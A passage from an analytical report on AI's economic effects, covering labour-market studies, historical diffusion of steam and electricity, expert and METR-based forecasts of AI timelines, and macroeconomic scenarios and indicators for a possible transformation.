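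The most serious doubt is about the size of the gap, which between 2022 and 2024 was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in a national survey, where the margin of error included zero. Large firms and exposed occupations make up more of the payroll sample than of the economy as a whole. The national figures may later show a similar gap, but for now the 19% finding applies only to the sample's employers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

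AI agents may be having a stronger effect than chatbots did. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analyzes 34.8 million job advertisements from US public companies. It measures a company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with the total use of AI agents. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure predicted 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, mainly for jobs below senior level. General AI use predicted no clear change after the paper accounted for exposure to agents. The method is indirect, because share prices reflect what investors expect, and a company can advertise fewer jobs without employing fewer people.

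Meanwhile, some kinds of AI-related work are growing. On Upwork, a freelance marketplace, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from this work rose by about 65%. But clerical staff may find it hard to move into such work.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026) of how well workers could adapt after losing a job to AI. Their measure of adaptive capacity combines workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. Most workers who are highly exposed to AI score fairly well because they are well-paid professionals. But about 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the US workforce, are in occupations with high exposure and low adaptive capacity, many of them clerical and administrative.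 An office assistant in a small town, for example, may have neither the savings nor the choice of employers that an accountant might have. Automation could therefore be very disruptive for this group even if it hardly affected total employment.

### Why large effects can take decades

Steam power had almost no visible effect on the British economy for decades after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimates that it added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 1830, and about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water power was often cheaper. The large gains came when high-pressure engines used less fuel and could power railways and ships.

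The delay with electricity was different. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many owners reasonably put off the new factory layouts that brought the large gains, because their existing equipment still worked and the best layouts often needed a new building.

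An office can also add AI without reorganizing its work. A clinic that uses AI to answer its phone saves some of the receptionist's time. It might save much more if patients' own AI assistants could book directly into its calendar, but that would mean changing the booking system, privacy rules and how doctors reserve time for emergencies.

Changes of this kind can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the "productivity J-curve". Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend one year redesigning the company's work. The company produces only 95 units that year, and its productivity appears to fall by 5% because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. If the new system then lets all 100 employees produce 110 units a year, productivity appears to jump, although part of the increase is a return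 on the earlier investment.

The J-curve could explain why firms spend heavily on AI and have gained little from it so far, but a disappointing technology would look the same during its first few years. Steam and electricity are also selective examples, because historians study them for how much they eventually changed. Many other inventions had small effects at first and never had large ones.

### How fast AI might spread

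In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a better AI method, building useful products with it, getting people to use those products, and reorganising institutions around them. A better model mainly speeds up the early stages. Hospitals, courts and companies still need time to learn where AI fails, change their rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

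Many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. In one survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use was equivalent to only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. In the studies of office workers, many people also had access to AI but saved only about 3% of their time.

One argument for faster change is that most offices already have what they need to use AI. To electrify, a factory owner had to buy motors and perhaps a new building, while an office can get a better model through the computers it owns. AI could also do part of the reorganisation, for example by converting old files or connecting two booking systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that sufficiently capable AI could join a company as a "drop-in remote worker". Firms would then have much less to redesign, because they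 already know how to give work to a new colleague.

So far, large companies have taken up agents faster than factories took up electric motors. The share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. If both technologies followed a standard S-shaped curve, that would be about four times as fast as motors spread after 1899, and agents would reach 90% of large companies in another four to five years. However, this comparison overstates AI's lead, because the factory figures measure the share of power that came from electricity, while a company counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department.

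Small effects in 2026 are therefore consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay, while those who expect faster change can point out that agents capable of finishing longer tasks are still new. Higher test scores won't settle the matter either, because AI could become much more capable while most organisations were slow to use it. Evidence from inside firms would be more useful:

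| Measure | If AI spreads slowly | If AI spreads quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases | Continue to rise far less than the amount of code | Begin to catch up as AI takes over review and testing |
| Established organisations | Gain much less than new ones for many years | Catch up within a few years |
| Smaller companies scaling agents | Remain well behind large ones | Follow them within a year or two |
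| Time that office staff save | Rises slowly from about 3% | Rises with each new generation of models |

A trial could test whether slow reorganisation or weak technology is limiting AI's effects on office work. Some offices would add an AI assistant to their existing routines, while others would get the same assistant along with time and money to redesign the work. Much larger gains in the second group would suggest that AI's present effects understate what it can do. If both groups gained little, the limit would more likely be the tool itself or tasks that neither group could automate.

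New companies may provide an answer sooner, because they have no old routines to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. If such companies won many customers from established firms while employing very few office staff, it would be hard to argue that AI's main effects were still decades away.

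## What timelines for single tasks say about the larger change

Forecasters who start from single tasks can either ask experts when AI will be able to do each one, or measure the length of tasks AI can already complete and extend the trend. Their dates for a much larger change range from the late 2020s to the end of the century.

### Asking experts about each task

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and covered 32 milestones. The table shows when the median respondent expected AI to have a 50% chance of reaching the four milestones closest to assistant work, and two others for comparison. The last column is a judgement, because few people have tested these tasks exactly as the survey worded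 them.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write short Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | About three years early |
| Serve phone-banking customers as well as a human operator | 2024 | Late, at least for unusual requests |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About three years early |
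| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |

Of the single-task milestones, phone banking is the closest to an office assistant's job. To meet it, software had to handle one-off requests, such as replacing a lost card, without annoying customers more than a person would. By 2024 software could answer most ordinary questions, but banks still needed staff for difficult calls.

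The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included tasks closer to a research assistant's. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and train it further without help. Agents probably reached this milestone early too, since those in Kirgis and colleagues' test ran hundreds of experiments on their own in 2026.

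### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could do the same for every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
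|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Forecasts have always put the date when machines can do every job at least half a century after the date when they can do every task. The date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the forecasts differ this way.

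Slow adoption should not explain it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the occupation date as requiring economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored that instruction.

The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, whereas someone who reads only "every task" may picture coding and translation.

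*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among the American public. About 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. People know the awkward parts of their own jobs better than those of a Nobel laureate's job. Over half of staff at Anthropic, which conducted the survey, expect AI to do that much of their work.

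Respondents also seem to pay little attention to exact thresholds. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a threshold of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of all of them. Leaving out the hardest tenth should make the forecast date much earlier, but it was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 forecast from 2016.

The 56-year gap is therefore better treated as a measure of how uncertain these forecasts are than as a real wait between two events. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions into one estimate for this reason, and finds that the earlier, task-based date gets far more publicity. The sample is also limited, since only about one in ten of the researchers contacted in the latest round responded, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish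 less.

### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take, instead of asking for opinions about each task. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

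METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which we can write as:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR first tested GPT-5 in August 2025, *h* was 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion, gives the 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8.

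On the same curve, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only at tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a test with a 50% pass mark can't show reliability. The 80% horizon only partly addresses this objection. METR (2026) notes that the 50% and 80% horizons come from one two-parameter curve, so an agent that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

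The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The faster rate depends somewhat on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed them in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR published a further update that November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

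The longest time-horizon estimates are the least reliable. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), and METR often had to guess how long the rest would take. When an agent solves nearly every task, the results also can't set an upper limit on its horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). METR later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

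Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who extends the trend from the easier stretch could overestimate progress over the next one.

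Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in several fields but very different levels. In mid-2025 the horizon was an hour or more for coding but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, as an office assistant does to book a room or fill in a form. Tesla's self-driving software had improved only about sixfold in three years.

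### When AI could finish a three-day task

Suppose an economist wants an assistant to combine three years of survey files, clean them and run a specified set of regressions, which would take a skilled newcomer three working days, or 24 hours. An AI system has an 80% horizon of three hours. If the trend continues, the wait is:

*months = doubling time × log₂(24 ÷ 3)*

The horizon has to double three times, which takes 12 months if it doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven. If a system reached three hours in April 2026, a successor would be able to do the task by April 2027 at the faster rate or January 2028 at the slower one.

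The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time. The second uses GPT-5's curve to estimate how long it will take to reach 95% reliability. The third keeps reliability at 80% but assumes the task takes three days for someone who already knows the project. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who may take up to ten times as long.

| Requirement | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
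|---|---|---|
| 80% success, three days for a newcomer | 12 months | 21 months |
| 95% success, three days for a newcomer | 23 months | 40 months |
| 80% success, three days for an insider | 25 months | 44 months |

Modest changes in what the employer needs can therefore double the wait. Even the later dates leave out much of the job:

- *Reliability.* A system with 80% success still fails one project in five, and the economist may not know which. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of METR's tasks punish a mistake, whereas an office assistant who pays an invoice twice can't simply try again.
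- *Context.* An assistant remembers that the 2019 survey coded income differently. Unless somebody wrote this down, an AI system has to discover it.
- *Unclear goals.* METR's original tasks come with full instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. The economist may not know what she wants until she sees the first results.
- *Physical work.* A horizon for software says nothing about how soon a machine could interview a family at home or receive visitors at the front desk.

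### Task lengths in real work

The tasks of OpenAI's researchers provide a check on the trend because they are seldom as tidy as METR's. In a November 2026 update to its research measurements, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered as much as its length, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

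We can fit METR's curve to these four success rates by using the middle of each range of task lengths.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, slightly slower than METR's latest trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% estimates are rough because they extend the curve well below two hours. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved.

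Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result from more detailed data. At 80% success, he finds a task length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. He expects the gap to keep widening.

Other tests of real work also give reason not to read the chart too literally. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable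 Tasks* (2026).

### From a task milestone to a transformation

Most forecasts of a rapid transformation assume that AI will speed up AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers broadly agreed that AI would first speed up coding, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles. They disagreed widely about when and how fast this would happen.

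Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, turns the idea into a calculation. It estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do 100%. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably use the AI after less than a year of adapting its work. The calculation has three steps:

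1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. Estimate how much less it would take for 20% of the tasks. Davidson's central guess is 10,000 times less.
3. Work out how fast developers could cross that gap through spending, better chips and better algorithms.

If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years. In the model, growth speeds up along the way because AI does more of the research and its success attracts investment. Davidson's central estimate is about three years.

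Automating office support would bring the economy close to the starting point. Office support receives about 8.4% of US wages, which is about 17% of cognitive work if cognitive work accounts for half of all pay. But the three-year estimate for what follows depends mainly on the guess that the gap is 10,000, and success at assistant tasks gives little evidence about the gap's size. At tenfold growth a year, a gap of 100 would take two years to close, and a gap of 100 million would take eight.

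The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, starts from a narrower milestone, an "automated coder" that can do all the programming at an AI company. Its model then has four more steps:

- a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret the experiments
- a superintelligent AI researcher, far better at this than the best people
- AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task
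- superintelligence, which far exceeds them

The original scenario had a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence about a year later. In December 2025 the group's new model delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by about three years, mainly because it predicted less help from AI before that point. The weakest step in the forecast is probably the one from coder to researcher, which depends on the ability to pick experiments worth running, which the group calls "research taste". METR's judgement tasks test something close to this, and models did worst on them. OpenAI's research intern works under human direction, so it comes before this step.

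*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, would raise their estimate of the chance that the pace of AI progress triples from 8% to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This is a substantial change, multiplying the odds by about 2.5, but they would still consider the acceleration unlikely after a milestone well beyond anything a research assistant does.

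### The range of dates

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. The "weak" version requires one system to pass a conversation test, solve a language puzzle, pass a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger version adds a longer conversation test, harder exams and assembling a detailed model car from its instructions. In July 2026, the central forecast dates for the two questions were four years apart.

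For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. The dates in the table assume that this happens.

| Who made the forecast | Milestone | Central date |
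|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, original scenario | AI that can do all coding at an AI company | March 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than most professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
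| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

Much of the range comes from differences between the milestones. Coding at one company is a small part of the economy, and the model car milestone also requires physical skill. But these differences can't explain the whole range, because the Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out physical work and still gets a later date than the AI Impacts question about every task. Every row is a forecast of what AI could do, not of what would happen to output, wages or the pace of discovery.

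### When a milestone is evidence about the trend

A milestone is better evidence about the larger change when the system that reached it wasn't built for that task. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess, so its victory was poor evidence about the automation of office work. A language model that learns to reconcile accounts has usually improved at correspondence and data cleaning too.

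Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", where a few tasks suddenly become easy while the rest stay hard, or "rising tides", where AI gradually improves at nearly all tasks. Experienced workers evaluated AI on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from O*NET, and their ratings fit "rising tides" much better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend lasts, models will complete most such tasks 88 to 97% of the time by 2030.

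This supports using one text task as evidence about others. However, the study defines success as work of "minimally sufficient quality" and includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly do from text.

Even within computer work, AI tends to improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answers. A new record in coding or mathematics is therefore mainly evidence about other such tasks, and may be a poor guide to how well AI can choose a research question.

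Forecasters' past errors follow a similar pattern, in that they have mostly underestimated the speed of progress on checkable work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that METR's longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, and November's result of about a working week is close to the 40-hour mark. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted growth of about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November result still implies tenfold annual growth. The AI Impacts respondents have also moved the date for every task earlier in each survey, by 19 years in total. Since they keep revising in the same direction, their original forecasts were probably too late.

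Forecasts have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI research as well. METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that its AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this speedup to help from AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi compares this estimate with that of Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. However, Anthropic redacted some of the strongest evidence from the published version of METR's study, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending could explain much of the acceleration.

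The forecasts that were too early, such as those for laundry folding and phone banking, mostly involve physical tasks and real workplaces. For ordinary research tasks inside AI companies, Naam finds that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of task AI could handle by a factor of more than 100. The scenario was far more accurate on METR's own tasks. It projected that AI would handle four-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes that August, tdo's readers took this as strong evidence against the scenario, but Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview reaching four hours in early 2026, only a few months late.

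For an employer who wants to hand an assistant's work to AI, the next doubling of METR's 50% horizon would be weaker evidence that AI can do the work than a similar rise in the 80% horizon on tasks like those at OpenAI. That rise in the 80% horizon had barely begun by October 2026.

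## What a transformative change would look like in the data

Unlike tests of AI's abilities, statistics on output, pay and investment can show whether AI has changed the economy. A change as large as the Industrial Revolution would eventually be obvious in these figures, but its first few years could look like an ordinary boom.

### Three futures over ten years

The table compares ten years of growth at 2% a year, close to the recent American rate, with ten years at 5% and at 30%.

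| | 2% a year | 5% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for output to double | 35 years | 14 years | 2.6 years |
| Output after ten years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 13.8 times |
| Labour share at which average pay would be no higher than at the start | 51% | 38% | 4.5% |
| Investment needed, as a share of output | 25% | 35% | more than 100% |
| Energy use after ten years | unchanged | 1.3 times | 11 times |
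| Technological progress in the decade, in years at today's rate | 10 | 28 | over 160 |

The starting values come from Korinek and colleagues. Workers receive 60% of income, the workforce grows by a third of a percent a year, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. The energy row also assumes that each unit of output needs 2% less energy every year.

Pay depends on both growth and the labour share. If workers kept 60% of income, average pay would rise by about 18% in the first future and 58% in the second. In the third, it would reach thirteen times its starting level. With growth of 30%, pay would more than double even if the labour share fell to 10%, but income from capital would grow about thirtyfold.

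The investment row uses the same relation between investment and growth as the earlier example of full automation. At today's productivity of capital, 30% growth would require the economy to invest about 122% of its output, which is impossible. If it invested half of its output, capital would need to be about two and a half times as productive as it is now.

Energy is a similar obstacle. Supplying eleven times as much energy within a decade would mean building power stations far faster than any large country ever has, unless the new output needed very little energy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because it has been difficult for economies to grow without damaging it more.

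The last row assumes that growth comes from TFP and that the labour share stays the same. At 5% growth, a decade would bring almost three decades of ordinary progress. This would be faster than the American boom of 1951 to 1973, when growth averaged about 4%, but people would still recognise the economy at the end of the decade.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek and colleagues wrote for the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy to the start of 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. Displaced workers must look for jobs, mostly in other occupations such as construction and care.

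| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than double |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
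| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario would meet Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold if it lasted, since TFP would be growing about seven times as fast as normal. The substantial scenario would fall short, though its 5.4% growth would exceed the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7% in 1999. Growth in the extreme scenario would still be only half of the 30% that defines explosive growth.

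Office support earns about 8.4% of American wages. If AI did all of it, the share of tasks done with AI would fall between its levels in the modest and substantial scenarios. The extreme scenario would require AI to do about half of all cognitive work. It would also require the share of tasks done with AI to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, from the roughly 1.4% that Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply for mid-2026.

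Nearly all the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital. Total labour income is 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI.

These results for pay depend heavily on how quickly businesses can add computers, buildings and other capital. Average pay in the extreme scenario ends up 9% below the path without AI if capital is slow to expand, and 30% above it if capital can expand without limit. The damage to cognitive workers can appear in either wages or unemployment, depending on how flexible wages are, so someone who tracked only one of the two could miss it. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay falls 42% below the path without AI, but their unemployment barely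 rises. With very rigid wages, their pay is slightly above that path, but 24% of them are out of work.

Even in the extreme scenario, faster discovery raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Their scenarios are therefore mainly about replacing office work and are a poor guide to what automated research might do.

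They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which hardly differ until after 2027. Ordinary figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with all three.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast average American economic growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049. They then repeated their forecasts assuming rapid AI progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, including all clerical work.

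| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' main forecast is higher than most official and private ones, which are close to 2%, but it is still an ordinary growth rate. Some earlier forecasts were higher. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 2023 estimates that AI would add 1.5 percentage points (Goldman Sachs) or 2.8 points (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) to annual growth.

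Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and expected it to raise TFP growth to only 2.5% a year by the late 2040s. The American economy would then be about 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast, a smaller gain than it makes by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons. They expected firms to adopt AI slowly, as happened with electricity and computers. They also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and the possibility that many people would leave the workforce. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

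Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had almost twenty years to use machines that matched people at most work for the same cost. The economists were also very uncertain about growth in that period, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%.

Published forecasts vary widely, and Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Better evidence about AI's abilities might therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. The finding is limited by the sample, since only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives a different and common explanation for the range of forecasts, which is that AI researchers expect artificial general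 intelligence and most economists don't.

### Productivity growth in late 2026

American productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group. If the faster growth lasted for a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. The current rate is still below that of the 1995 to 2004 boom, when productivity grew by nearly 3% a year.

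Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration. It began when investment in AI was still small, and at about the same time Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses more often. He also finds that sectors using more AI tended to have larger improvements in productivity, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, which uses little AI but improved a great deal, though Syverson acknowledges that leaving out an inconvenient sector is hard to justify.

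More recent figures don't show a further acceleration. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish news report on the official data. It grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If AI agents were already having a large effect, we would expect these numbers to rise as agents spread. The latest figure will probably be revised up, because the government later raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

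Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so he would win with growth of about 1% a year for the rest of the decade.

Winning would not show that AI had transformed the economy, or even that generative AI had caused the improvement. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a co-founder of Brynjolfsson's company reports that another co-founder, Daniel Rock, thinks the current gains probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to have affected national figures.

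### Signs to watch

The thresholds below are rough judgements of what would suggest a transformation rather than a strong boom. The TFP threshold is the lower end of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition, and the labour productivity threshold follows from it, assuming a labour share of 60%.

| Sign | Recent American reading | Threshold | When it might move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate, ten-year government bonds | About 2% in 2025 | Above 5% for several years, without a debt crisis | Early |
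| Private investment | About 18% of GDP in 2024 | Above 25% | Early |
| Electricity use | Data centres used about 4% of the total in 2023 | Total use rising by 10% a year | Early for data centres, later for the total |
| Labour share, business sector | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 | A fall of more than 1 point a year for five years | As firms automate |
| Labour productivity | 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 5% a year for five years | Late |
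| TFP | About 1% a year in the five years to 2025 | 3% a year for five years | Late |

Real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, could move before AI has changed production at all. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect high returns want to borrow. A standard approximation is:

*real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth in consumption per person)*

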